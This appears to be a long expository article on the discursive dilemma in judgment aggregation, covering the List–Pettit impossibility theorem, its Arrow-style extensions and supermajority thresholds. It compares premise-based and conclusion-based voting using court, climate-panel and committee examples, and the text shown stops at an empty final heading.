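# The discursive dilemma in expert panels: aggregating judgments on premises or on conclusions

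## How a majority can accept every premise and reject the conclusion

The discursive dilemma can arise when a group votes on propositions that depend logically on one another. Even if every member's views are consistent, the views that win a majority can contradict each other. Courts, hiring committees, company boards and panels of scientific advisers all face this problem because they answer one question by first answering others.

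In judgment aggregation, the field that studies this problem, a *judgment* is a yes-or-no answer to whether a proposition is true. The *agenda* is the set of logically connected propositions that a group must judge. Usually some of them serve as premises and one as the conclusion. In a *conjunctive argument*, the conclusion holds exactly when all its premises hold. In a *disjunctive argument*, the conclusion holds when at least one of several sufficient conditions holds.

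### Three judges and a contract

The standard illustration comes from law. A plaintiff sues for breach of contract before a court of three judges. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise, so the argument for liability is conjunctive. All three judges accept that rule. They disagree about the facts and the contract, and the philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, set out their votes as follows (the bottom row adds the count):

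| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Judge 1 thinks the contract was valid but that the defendant did nothing it forbade, and so finds no liability. Judge 2 thinks the defendant's conduct would have breached a valid contract but that none existed, and so also finds no liability. Judge 3 thinks there was a valid contract and that the defendant breached it, and so finds the defendant liable. Each judge's reasoning is consistent. But the bottom row shows that the panel holds, by two votes to one in each case, that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. A single judge could not hold all three views without contradiction.

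The court's verdict therefore depends on how it counts votes. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, which here makes the defendant liable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each member reaches a conclusion privately and the group votes only on that, which here clears the defendant. Pettit (2001) points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that both are familiar ways of running a meeting. A chair may take a show of hands on each consideration and derive the conclusion from the results, or may hand out ballots on the final question. In *The One and the Many*, the law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1993) found it troubling that the verdict could depend on the procedure, since courts are supposed to decide cases on their merits and not by an unconsidered choice of voting protocol.

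A member's *judgment set* consists of the propositions that the member accepts, so each judge's row in the table records one judgment set. The members' judgment sets together form a *profile*. An *aggregation rule*, as List (2012) defines it in *Judgment aggregation*, takes a profile and returns a judgment set for the group. Majority voting on every proposition is one such rule, but it can take three consistent judgment sets and return an inconsistent one.

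### The same contradiction on an expert panel

Christian List moves the problem from the courtroom to a panel of climate experts in *Paradoxes*, a page of his online introduction to the subject. The panel has to judge three propositions. One is that annual global carbon dioxide emissions are above some threshold X. Another is that if emissions are above X, the global temperature will rise by at least 2 degrees Celsius over the next two decades. The last is that the temperature will in fact rise by that much. The experts split into three equal camps:

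| | Emissions above X? | If above X, then 2°C? | 2°C rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the panel | yes | yes | yes |
| One third | yes | no | no |
| One third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each expert's views are again consistent. The experts in the middle row accept the emissions figure but doubt that it leads to 2 degrees of warming. Those in the row below accept the link but doubt the emissions figure. Yet if the panel reported its majority findings, it would state that emissions are above X, that emissions above X lead to a rise of 2 degrees, and that no such rise is coming. Two thirds of the panel would support each finding.

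Unlike the judges in the court case, the climate experts vote on the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion, a difference that matters for real panels. The judges all accepted their rule because it came from contract law, whereas a third of the experts reject the connection between emissions and temperature.

### From courts to any group that must give reasons

The modern literature on the problem began with a broader question about courts. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked why three or nine judges should do better than one. Their answer depended on what a vote expresses. Three children who vote between the movies and miniature golf are reporting preferences, and none of them can be wrong. When three stewards at a horse race vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, they are judging a matter of fact, so if they disagree, at least one of them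 is mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager likened judges to the stewards. They compared a judge's vote to a marble drawn from a bag, with white for a correct decision and blue for a wrong one. The share of white marbles represents the judge's *competence*. When a group votes on premises, competence is the probability that a member judges a given premise correctly.

The contradiction appears only in the last pages of that article, in a criminal appeal whose votes run the opposite way from those in the contract case. List and Pettit trace the contract case to the 1993 article. Later surveys are sometimes less precise about its source. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, credits the contract case to the 1986 article and records that Kornhauser introduced the name "doctrinal paradox" in 1992.

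Others had noticed the pattern much earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the French mathematician Poisson seems to have pointed out a problem with the same structure in 1837, and the Italian legal theorist Vacca did so in 1921. In 1952 Georges Guilbaud stated the problem in full generality. Logical connections between questions rule out certain combinations of answers, and he wrote that majority rule "may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement" (quoted in Camps, Mora and Saumell, *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, 2010).

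Pettit extended the problem beyond the law. He preferred the word "discursive" because the difficulty needs no shared legal doctrine, only "the enterprise of making group judgments on the basis of reasons". He preferred "dilemma" because the group faces a choice between two flawed options, which is not strictly a paradox. The group may contradict itself if it follows its members' votes on every proposition, but it may have to overrule a majority of them on something to stay consistent. List and Pettit then proved that no voting rule meeting a few modest conditions can rule out the contradiction.

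Many kinds of groups must give reasons for their decisions. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a promotions committee has to judge whether a candidate is formally qualified, has enough experience and is likely to work well with colleagues, and then whether to promote. The votes can also be months apart. A political party might decide by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it votes in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere, its earlier votes already bear on the answer. An expert body that publishes a series of reports over several years could be in the same position, with a different majority supporting each report.

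Writers often use *doctrinal paradox* and *discursive dilemma* interchangeably, but the doctrinal paradox is the problem as legal scholars first described it in courts, where legal doctrine fixes which premises decide the verdict. Kornhauser and Sager were struck that two respectable ways of counting the same votes produce opposite verdicts. The discursive dilemma is the general problem that majority judgments on connected propositions can contradict each other even when each member's judgments are consistent. List thinks "majority inconsistency" would be a better name.

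Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains what changes when the dilemma is treated as a contradiction among propositions instead of a conflict of methods. In his reconstruction of the court case, the court accepts the rule of contract law as well as the validity of the contract, the breach and the refusal of damages. All four propositions have the same status, so there is no longer a distinction between premises and conclusion. Mongin grants that this may be a questionable simplification in law, but it shows that a group that contradicts itself can keep its verdict and give up a premise, an option that is easy to miss when the problem is framed as a choice between two procedures. The climate panel could stand by its forecast of less than 2 degrees and withdraw either the claim about emissions or the claim about their effect.

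### Different majorities, different people

The contradiction arises because the majorities for the different propositions consist of different people. A commenter on the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* made this point and compared inferring that "the majority" must accept the conclusion to inferring that if someone believes one premise and someone believes the other, then someone must believe what follows from both.

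Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each includes more than half of the group. If each majority accepts a proposition, the shared member accepts both, so the two propositions cannot contradict each other as long as she is consistent. Three majorities may have no member common to all of them, so the three propositions they accept can be jointly inconsistent. In the contract case, Judges 1 and 3 find that the contract is valid, Judges 2 and 3 find that it was breached, and Judges 1 and 2 reject liability, so no judge belongs to all three majorities.

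This is why the problem arises only on agendas of some complexity. According to List, majority voting can produce inconsistent results once the agenda contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from them can. Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox is an example. If three voters rank the options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Any two of these majority preferences can hold in a single ranking, but all three cannot.

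In a conjunctive argument, the people who accept the conclusion are exactly those who accept every premise. Each premise may have a comfortable majority even if only a minority, or nobody, accepts them all. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

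How small the overlap can get is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a share *s* of a panel accepts each of *k* premises, so that a share 1 − *s* rejects each of them. The people who reject at least one premise are most numerous when nobody rejects more than one. They then make up *k*(1 − *s*) of the panel, or the whole of it if that figure reaches 1. They are fewest when the same people reject everything, in which case they make up just 1 − *s*. Everyone else accepts all the premises. The share of the panel that accepts all of them therefore lies between

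max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *s*)) and *s*.

| Number of premises | Share accepting each premise | Smallest possible share accepting all | Largest possible share accepting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the court) | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 (the workers) | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| 6 | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| 6 | 80% | 0% | 80% |

If 80% of a ten-member panel accepts each of three premises, two members reject each premise. If they are different members each time, six people reject at least one premise and four accept the conclusion. With six premises at 90% support, one member rejects each premise. If that is a different member each time, the panel accepts every premise nine to one and rejects the conclusion six to four. With six premises at 80% support, the ten members cast twelve rejections, which is enough for every member to reject at least one premise. The panel could then accept each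 premise eight to two and reject the conclusion unanimously.

By the same formula, if more than 1 − 1/(2*k*) of the members support each of the *k* premises, a majority must accept all of them. That means more than 75% for two premises, about 83% for three, and about 92% for six. A long argument therefore needs near-unanimous support for every premise to guarantee a majority for the conclusion.

Real premises rarely have equal support. When support differs, the share of the panel that accepts every premise can be no larger than the support for the least popular one. It can be no smaller than 1 minus the sum of the shares that reject each premise, or zero if that sum exceeds 1. For example, if three premises have 95%, 80% and 60% support, between 35% and 60% of the panel accepts all three. Finding the exact share requires each member's complete set of answers or a separate vote on the conclusion.

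### When the reverse can happen

In a conjunctive argument, a panel with consistent members cannot reject a premise and accept the conclusion by majority vote. Camps and colleagues show this by dividing a jury into fractions. Let *x* be the fraction that accepts both of two premises, *y* the fraction that accepts only the first, and *z* the fraction that accepts only the second. Support for the conclusion is *x*, and support for the premises is *x* + *y* and *x* + *z*. If *x* is more than half, so are both sums. The argument works for any number of premises, since everyone who accepts the conclusion also accepts each premise. The two procedures can therefore disagree only when the premise-based procedure yields a yes and the conclusion-based procedure yields a no.

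In a disjunctive argument, where any one premise is enough to establish the conclusion, a majority can instead reject every premise and accept the conclusion. Suppose a government asks three biologists whether a fish stock will collapse. The possible causes are overfishing, warming water and disease, and each biologist believes in a different one and rejects the other two. The panel then rejects each cause by two votes to one, although all three biologists expect a collapse.

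Kornhauser and Sager ended their 1986 article with a criminal appeal of this form. A convicted defendant asks for a reversal on two grounds, that the police coerced his confession and that the court selected the jury improperly. Either would be enough. One judge accepts only the confession complaint, another accepts only the jury complaint, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges think the trial was defective, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so a court that votes issue by issue upholds the conviction. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result unfair to the defendant, although they also saw some merit in requiring judges to agree on a rationale.

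The two patterns have the same structure, with acceptance and rejection swapped. As List and Pettit observe, saying that a conclusion holds if P or Q holds amounts to saying that it fails if both P and Q fail. A majority against each route therefore corresponds to a majority for each premise, and the overlap now consists of the people who reject every route. A corresponding bound also applies. If a share *s* of the panel accepts each of *k* routes, the share that accepts at least one lies between *s* and *ks* (or 100%, if *ks* exceeds 1). For example, if a different tenth of the panel accepts each of six routes, 60% accept the conclusion.

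A majority can also reject a premise and accept the conclusion when some members hold the conclusion on grounds that the argument leaves out. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, which Patricia thinks is better at the bistro and Lisa thinks is better at the rib place. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants to go to the bistro because it is just around the corner. Suppose the argument for the bistro is that food quality should decide and that the bistro serves the better food. Only Patricia accepts the second premise, but the bistro still wins by two votes to one.

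Kornhauser and Sager regard this case as paradoxical in form only, because the friends are expressing preferences and nobody needs to inspect their reasons. The same structure is more serious on an expert panel. List's climate argument, for instance, is not strictly conjunctive. High carbon dioxide emissions together with the link to temperature would guarantee the 2-degree rise, but an expert could deny that emissions are above X and still expect the rise, say because of other gases. If most of the panel thought that way, it would reject the claim about emissions and accept the forecast without contradiction. So a panel's vote against a premise and for the conclusion raises the question of whether the conclusion depends on that premise or the argument has listed only one of several ways it could be true.

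### Judgments and degrees of belief

List and Pettit treat judgments as all-or-nothing and set aside how to combine people's degrees of confidence. But experts often have views that a yes or no conveys badly. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a proposition. *Pooling* combines several people's probabilities into one, and *linear pooling* does so by taking their weighted average. With equal weights, credences of 20%, 50% and 80% pool to 50%.

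Converting credences back into votes requires an *acceptance threshold*, the minimum credence at which a person counts as accepting a proposition. The choice of threshold affects the tally, because an expert with a credence of 60% in a premise votes yes if the threshold is 50% and no if it is 75%.

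## Why no voting rule meets every reasonable condition

By List and Pettit's theorem, any rule a group might adopt to avoid the contradictions of majority voting fails at least one of a few conditions that look like minimum requirements. The theorem covers any agenda that contains two propositions P and Q, the conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. The contract case has this form if the judges take the legal rule for granted. P is then the proposition that the contract was valid, Q is the proposition that it was breached, and "P and Q" amounts to liability.

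### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a group has *n* members, with *n* at least 2. Let *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ be their judgment sets and let *F* be the aggregation rule, so that *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) is the judgment set of the group. List and Pettit assume that each member's set is complete (it contains every proposition on the agenda or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains everything on the agenda that follows from it). They place these conditions on *F*:

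| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any combination of rational individual judgment sets. | *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) exists for every profile of complete, consistent and deductively closed sets. |
| Anonymity | Members count equally. | *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) = *F*(*B*₁, …, *B*ₙ) whenever *B*₁, …, *B*ₙ are the same sets in a different order. |
| Systematicity | The votes on a proposition alone decide it, and the same rule applies to every proposition. | There is one function *f* such that, for every proposition *p* and every profile, the group accepts *p* exactly when *f*(*v*₁(*p*), …, *v*ₙ(*p*)) = 1. Here *v*ᵢ(*p*) is 1 if member *i* accepts *p* and 0 otherwise. |
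| Collective rationality | The group is as rational as its members. | *F*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) is complete, consistent and deductively closed. |

No rule satisfies all four.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity. Under these conditions, only the number of votes for a proposition matters, so the group must treat two propositions with equally many votes the same way. In the contract case, P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two votes out of three, so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has declined to accept.

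The argument extends to any larger odd number of members. Each added pair, with one member who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, adds one vote to each of the three propositions. For an even number, there is a profile in which exactly half the group accepts "P and Q". The group must then accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither.

The proof does not assume majority voting, so it covers every other threshold too. Requiring two-thirds support leads to the first contradiction, and requiring unanimity leads to the second.

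### An analogue of Arrow's theorem

Systematicity is the easiest of the four conditions to question. It combines *independence*, the requirement that the group's view of a proposition depend only on the votes on that proposition, with neutrality, the requirement that the same voting standard apply to every proposition. Neutrality forbids a court from requiring a two-thirds majority to find a breach but only a simple majority to find a valid contract. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, finds no normative case for systematicity. The condition ignores what the propositions mean, and it makes premises and conclusions interchangeable although premises are reasons for conclusions and not the reverse.

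In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) dropped neutrality. They kept universal domain, collective rationality and independence, and added a *unanimity principle*, under which the group accepts any proposition that every member accepts. They proved that on agendas with enough logical connections, the only rules that meet these conditions are *dictatorships*, in which the group always adopts the judgment set of one particular member.

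The economist Kenneth Arrow had reached a similar conclusion about preferences in 1951. Suppose a group wants a rule for combining any possible rankings of three or more options into one ranking. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, and the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow showed that any rule that meets these conditions must follow a single member. Dietrich and List treated a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "*x* is better than *y*" and derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from their own theorem.

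To have enough connections, the agenda must contain at least three propositions that conflict only when taken all together, as in every example so far. Such a set is called *minimally inconsistent*. The agenda must also be *path-connected*, meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition to any other. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, implies the second. These other propositions must be compatible with the first proposition and, separately, with the denial of the second.

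The chains extend a coalition's power from one proposition to another. Suppose a coalition can carry *p* against everyone else, and *p* together with *r* implies *q*. Suppose also that all members accept *r*, that the coalition accepts *p* and therefore *q*, and that everyone else rejects *p* and *q*. The group accepts *r* by unanimity and *p* because of the coalition, so it must accept *q*. Only the coalition voted for *q*, so by independence it can carry *q* too. If chains connect all the propositions, the same coalitions can carry each of them, which restores neutrality.

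The contract case shows how one person then ends up with the power to decide. If any two judges can carry a proposition, Judges 1 and 3 carry P and Judges 2 and 3 carry Q. The court must then accept "P and Q", which only Judge 3 supports, so Judge 3 alone can carry a proposition. In a larger group, repeating this step narrows the winning coalition until one member is left.

The last requirement is more technical. The agenda must contain a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are negated. Without this requirement, strange rules remain possible. On the agenda P, Q and "P if and only if Q", for example, a panel of three stays consistent if it accepts exactly those propositions that an odd number of its members accept. A proposition accepted by one member would then be rejected if a second member also accepted it.

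Many standard examples are not path-connected. For these, Dietrich and List proved a companion theorem that still assumes systematicity but not path-connectedness or the unanimity principle. The only rules that meet its conditions are dictatorships and *inverse* dictatorships, in which the group always believes the opposite of what one member believes.

| Agenda | Covered if all propositions share one rule? | Covered if each proposition may have its own rule? |
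|---|---|---|
| Valid contract, breach, liability (legal rule fixed) | yes | no |
| Emissions above X, link to 2°C, 2°C rise | yes | no |
| Valid contract, breach, liability, and the legal rule itself | yes | yes |
| Rankings of three or more options | yes | yes |

The stronger theorem applies when the court votes on the legal rule, but Mongin suspects that this is an artefact of classical logic. In that logic, "liable if and only if valid and breached" is true whenever both sides are false, so a judge who finds no valid contract and no liability is committed to the rule. A real judge could reach both findings and still reject the rule because she thinks liability also depends on something else, such as proof of damage. Under a reading of "if and only if" that allows this, the chains break and the dictatorship result no longer applies.

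Some rules outside the theorem's range avoid dictatorship, but they are hardly attractive. Mongin gives one for the court whose legal rule is fixed. The court affirms validity, breach or liability only if all the judges affirm it, and otherwise denies it. Its findings cannot conflict, because all the judges affirm liability exactly when all of them affirm both premises. In the contract case, however, the court would find that there was no valid contract and no breach, even though two of its three judges disagree with each finding. A panel of fifty experts would deny a premise if even one of them doubted it.

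Vetoes of this kind are hard to avoid. Mongin reports a result by Nehring and Puppe that applies even to the small agenda of P, Q and "P and Q". If a rule satisfies independence, never lets extra support count against a proposition, and can produce every rational group judgment set, then it gives at least one member a veto over at least one proposition.

### Giving up one condition at a time

A group may not need universal domain if its members disagree in an orderly way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proves that the impossibility no longer holds under *unidimensional alignment*, where the members can be arranged in a single line so that, for each proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle belongs to the majority on every proposition. Majority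 voting therefore produces that person's judgment set, which is consistent.

The three judges cannot form such a line. Each question separates a different judge from the other two, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. In a conjunctive argument, alignment usually means that members differ only in their general scepticism, so anyone who accepts the most doubtful premise also accepts the easier ones. Support for the conclusion then equals support for the least popular premise. Majority judgments can become inconsistent when different experts doubt different premises, which is likely if each premise belongs to a different speciality. List and Pettit mention that discussion might produce alignment, but no group can count on that.

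Giving up anonymity does little to avoid the impossibility. Mongin notes that Pauly and van Hees strengthened List and Pettit's theorem by replacing anonymity with the weaker condition that there is no dictator. So on the agenda of P, Q and "P and Q", giving the best-informed members extra votes does not help if systematicity is kept. List and Pettit describe a milder arrangement, in which a chair or board steps in only when the votes conflict. But this gives up systematicity as well, because the votes on a proposition no longer settle it.

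Most practical remedies give up systematicity, and with it independence. The group votes on some propositions and lets the results settle others, as in the premise-based procedure. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, lists other options. Under sequential rules, the group votes in a fixed order and skips any question that earlier results have answered. Distance-based rules pick the consistent judgment set closest overall to the members' own. Dietrich also points out that a rule without independence cannot prevent certain kinds of strategic voting and agenda manipulation.

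These rules also require a decision about which propositions come first. In the contract case, a court that votes on validity and then on breach has to find the defendant liable. If it votes on liability first and validity second, it has to deny the breach, even though two of its three judges believe there was one. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell which propositions deserve priority. One member may want to judge P, Q and R separately and infer whether all three hold. Another may be more confident that they do not all hold than about any one of them, and want to reason backwards from that.

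A group can also give up completeness and leave some questions undecided. If it accepts only what every member accepts, it meets all of List and Pettit's other conditions, but it will rarely decide much. According to Mongin's survey, there are few alternatives. If an agenda has enough connections and the group must accept whatever follows from its judgments, the only rules that satisfy independence and the unanimity principle are *oligarchies*, in which the group accepts exactly what all the members of some fixed subgroup accept. If everyone is to count equally, that subgroup must be the whole panel, so the rule requires unanimity.

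List and Pettit see little use in giving up consistency or deductive closure, because contradictory judgments cannot guide action. Mongin notes that when members give probabilities instead of judgments, similar conditions permit genuine compromises between them, although the impossibility returns under stronger conditions.

### How large a supermajority has to be

Supermajority rules are a common way to let a group leave some propositions undecided. The group accepts a proposition if its support exceeds some threshold, accepts the negation if the negation's support does, and otherwise takes no position. Whether this rules out a contradiction depends on how high the threshold is.

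Take an argument with *k* premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The panel contradicts itself if it accepts all *k* premises and also the denial of the conclusion, which makes *k* + 1 propositions. Suppose more than a share *t* of the panel supports each one. Then less than 1 − *t* rejects any given one, and fewer than (*k* + 1)(1 − *t*) of the members reject at least one of them. If that number is no greater than 1, somebody rejects none. That person accepts all the premises and denies the conclusion, which a consistent member cannot do. The panel is therefore safe if

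(*k* + 1)(1 − *t*) ≤ 1, or equivalently *t* ≥ *k*/(*k* + 1).

A lower threshold is not enough. If the panel splits into *k* + 1 equal camps and each camp rejects a different one of the *k* + 1 propositions, every camp is consistent, but exactly *k*/(*k* + 1) of the panel supports each proposition. *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List 2006) gives an example with four people and three premises, in which 75% of the group supports each premise and 75% denies that all three are true.

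| Number of premises | Support must exceed | Votes needed on a panel of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 (67%) | 14 |
| 3 | 3/4 (75%) | 16 |
| 6 | 6/7 (86%) | 18 |
| 10 | 10/11 (91%) | 19 |

If the panel also votes on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, that vote counts as one more premise. With six premises, the threshold then rises to 7/8, or 87.5%. In List's more general version, the threshold depends on the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set that the agenda allows. Larger and more complex agendas usually allow larger sets, so the threshold moves closer to unanimity.

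These thresholds prevent the panel from endorsing a contradiction, but they do not ensure that it reaches a conclusion. In the earlier example, a ten-member panel accepts each of six premises by nine votes to one and rejects the conclusion by six to four. At a threshold of 6/7, neither four votes nor six are enough, so the panel endorses all six premises but takes no position on the conclusion, the question that prompted the exercise.

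Conversely, if the same panel supports each premise by eight to two and all ten members reject the conclusion, it endorses the rejection and takes no position on any premise. Readers of its report would learn that the argument fails but not where. In the contract case, the three judges would need unanimity on every question, so the court would decide nothing.

The panel could fill the gap by accepting whatever follows from its endorsed premises. It would then avoid contradiction, but it could be committed to a conclusion that few of its members believe. On a panel of 700, suppose 601 members accept each of six premises, just enough for the panel to endorse them. If a separate group of 99 members rejects each premise, 594 members reject at least one. The panel would then assert a conclusion that only 106 members, about 15%, accept. List compares the problem to the lottery paradox, in which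 someone believes that each of a million tickets will lose and also that one of them will win. He notes that only a threshold of unanimity generally ensures that a group accepts all the implications of the propositions it accepts.

List also suggests the more modest aim of avoiding only the more blatant contradictions. A contradiction spread over many propositions is less blatant than one between a statement and its negation, and a threshold above (*m* − 1)/*m* excludes any contradiction among *m* or fewer propositions. For example, a panel that requires more than 80% support for each proposition cannot contradict itself across five propositions, though it can across seven. This is useful for a body that publishes hundreds of loosely related findings. It is less useful for a panel whose whole report is one long argument, because the contradiction it should worry about runs through all the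 steps.

Another drawback of a fixed threshold is that it is set for the worst possible profile, so it can be stricter than the actual profile requires. If 60% of a panel holds the same consistent view on every question and the rest are scattered, a threshold of 6/7 may leave everything undecided. *Local Supermajorities* (Cariani 2015) explores rules whose threshold depends partly on the members' actual opinions. Its guiding condition, "Block Preservation", requires the group to accept any judgment set that a majority of members accepts. These rules again violate independence, since whether a proposition passes can depend on the votes on others.

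### When the premises bring the problem back

The premise-based procedure avoids these gaps, but Dietrich and Mongin (2010) showed in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* that it does not always avoid the impossibility. The procedure seems to avoid it because independence applies only to the premises, and premises such as "the contract was valid" and "the defendant breached it" can be true or false in any combination. Dietrich and Mongin required the votes on each premise alone to settle that premise. For everything else on the agenda, they required only that the group accept any proposition that all members accept.

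Majority voting on the premises already fails this modest demand in the case of the three workers, who would have to make a sacrifice that all three oppose. This cannot happen with two premises and an odd number of voters, because the two majorities share a member, who also accepts the conclusion. Dietrich and Mongin's first condition separates the same cases. It requires a minimally inconsistent set that contains at least three premises, which an argument with six premises has but an argument from two premises to their conjunction lacks.

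For a dictatorship to follow from independence alone, chains of conditional entailments must also connect the premises to one another, though each step may also use conclusions. A version of the earlier requirement about negating an even number of propositions must hold too. When all these conditions hold, the only possible rules let one member dictate the group's view of every premise. If the premises also determine everything else on the agenda, that member dictates everything. If the group may leave some questions open, the result is an oligarchy instead of a dictatorship.

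Premises that are logically independent of one another can still be connected in this way through the conclusions. Suppose three inspectors judge whether each of three safeguards at a chemical plant works. The plant gets a full licence if all three work and has to close if none does. If each inspector distrusts a different safeguard and trusts the other two, majority voting passes all three, and the plant gets a full licence that no inspector supports. If each inspector trusts a different safeguard and distrusts the other two, majority voting fails all three, and the plant closes although every inspector thinks one safeguard works. A stricter standard for passing a safeguard prevents the unwanted licence but not the unwanted closure, and a laxer standard does the reverse. Dietrich and Mongin's theorem implies that the only way to avoid both outcomes while deciding each safeguard by the votes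 on it alone is to defer to a single inspector.

With a single conjunctive conclusion, the chains are missing and some non-dictatorial rules remain. For instance, the panel could accept a premise only if every member does. But in a variant of the theorem, Dietrich and Mongin showed that no non-dictatorial rule remains if the group applies the same rule to all the premises and their negations, as majority voting does. With three or more premises, a panel that votes this way may overrule a unanimous view of the conclusion.

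Premises that depend on each other logically are riskier still, because votes on them can conflict even before the panel considers the conclusion. The wording of a premise can create such a dependence by accident. In classical logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a member of the climate panel who denies the claim about emissions must accept the premise that links emissions to the temperature. Dietrich and Mongin point out that the two premises typically become independent if the link is read as it would be in ordinary speech, as a claim about what high emissions would cause. Panels whose premises begin with "if the previous step holds" therefore need to tell members who reject that step how to vote on the premise that follows.

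A group can also drop the requirement that unanimity on the conclusion be decisive. Mongin's reason for doing so is that unanimity can be spurious. The three workers agree that the sacrifice is a bad idea, but each for a reason the other two consider mistaken, so it is not obvious that their agreement should count for more than their votes on the premises.

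## What each procedure gains and gives up

The premise-based and conclusion-based procedures both keep a group from contradicting itself. A group that votes on the premises can explain its verdict, but most or even all of its members may reject that verdict. If the group votes only on the conclusion, it follows the majority's verdict but cannot explain it.

### How a group runs each procedure

In the premise-based procedure, a group first chooses its premises and the rule that connects them to the conclusion. The members then vote on each premise, and the majority view becomes the group's view. Applying the rule to these results gives the group's conclusion. This step takes no judgment, and members don't have to say what they think of the conclusion.

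Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, give two conditions under which the premise-based procedure always produces consistent and complete judgments. First, any inconsistent set of premises or their denials must contain two that conflict with each other. Otherwise, the majority judgments on the premises alone can be inconsistent. Second, every possible combination of answers on the premises must settle the conclusion.

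The contract case meets both conditions, but the climate panel's argument may not settle its conclusion if members read the link between emissions and temperature as a causal claim. If the panel rejected the claim about emissions, it could conclude nothing about the temperature, because other gases could still cause the warming, and it would finish its votes without a forecast.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, each member works through the argument privately and may rely on evidence that her colleagues would dismiss. The group then votes only on the conclusion and takes no position on the premises. In the contract case, the court clears the defendant but cannot say whether the contract was invalid or the defendant kept to it, and two of the three judges reject each explanation.

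### Why a group might want to decide its reasons

Pettit argues that groups should reason as groups, which he calls the "collectivization of reason". In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List separates two demands behind this view. *Conversability* is the ability to justify a decision with reasons the group has itself adopted. *Integrity* requires the group's judgments to fit together across issues and over time. People ordinarily expect both of an individual, and on this view they may also expect both of a court or a government.

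Stated reasons also make a decision easier to challenge. A candidate who learns that a promotions committee found her experience too short can dispute that finding, but a bare vote of four to three gives her little to respond to. According to List, supporters of this approach worry that a majority without stated reasons may be acting on a passing passion.

Consistency over time involves a similar trade-off. If the party that voted in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending treats those votes as premises in September, it has to cut spending elsewhere, even if most of its members now oppose the cuts. Its programme stays coherent, but the members who attend in September have less say than those who attended earlier, unless the party reopens one of the old votes.

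The reasons a group adopts in this way may not be its members' reasons. In the contract case, the premise-based procedure gives the court a complete justification for holding the defendant liable, but only Judge 3 believes it. With three or more premises, every panel member may reject some part of the justification. Whoever writes the report then has to defend an argument that she doesn't fully accept.

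### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

List contrasts Pettit's view with a "minimal liberal account", which he describes without endorsing. He bases it on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of "incompletely theorized" agreements, in which people settle what to do and leave the deeper reasons open.

In one of his examples, every member of a legislature wants to protect a natural habitat, some for its scientific value, some for religious reasons, and some because it attracts tourists. Each reason would be enough to justify protection, but a majority rejects each one, so a premise-based vote would leave the habitat unprotected. Even if the religious reason won, officially declaring that the habitat deserves protection as God's creation could offend an atheist who would have voted for the policy. On the minimal liberal account, a legislature that already agrees on an action gains little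 by trying to settle its reasons, and doing so could undermine the agreement.

List then imagines the same pattern of votes in a criminal court. Three judges each think the defendant should go to prison, but for a different crime. He favours voting on the premises here, because the court owes the defendant a legal justification and no single charge has majority support. If the three judges instead think a trial was unfair, each because of a different procedural flaw, he leans towards voting on the conclusion and granting a retrial. The choice therefore depends on what the group has to justify and to whom, and on which mistake would be worse.

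Expert panels resemble the courts more than the legislature. The legislators' reasons can all be good, since a habitat can be scientifically valuable and also attract tourists. But when two experts reject different premises of the same argument, each thinks the other has a fact wrong. Keeping their reasons private doesn't protect anyone's convictions, and it hides a disagreement that further research might resolve. List suggests that a group should probably decide clearly factual premises when it can do so without great difficulty. He adds that even a factual question can be so divisive that a group does better to leave it off the agenda.

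### When every member rejects the conclusion

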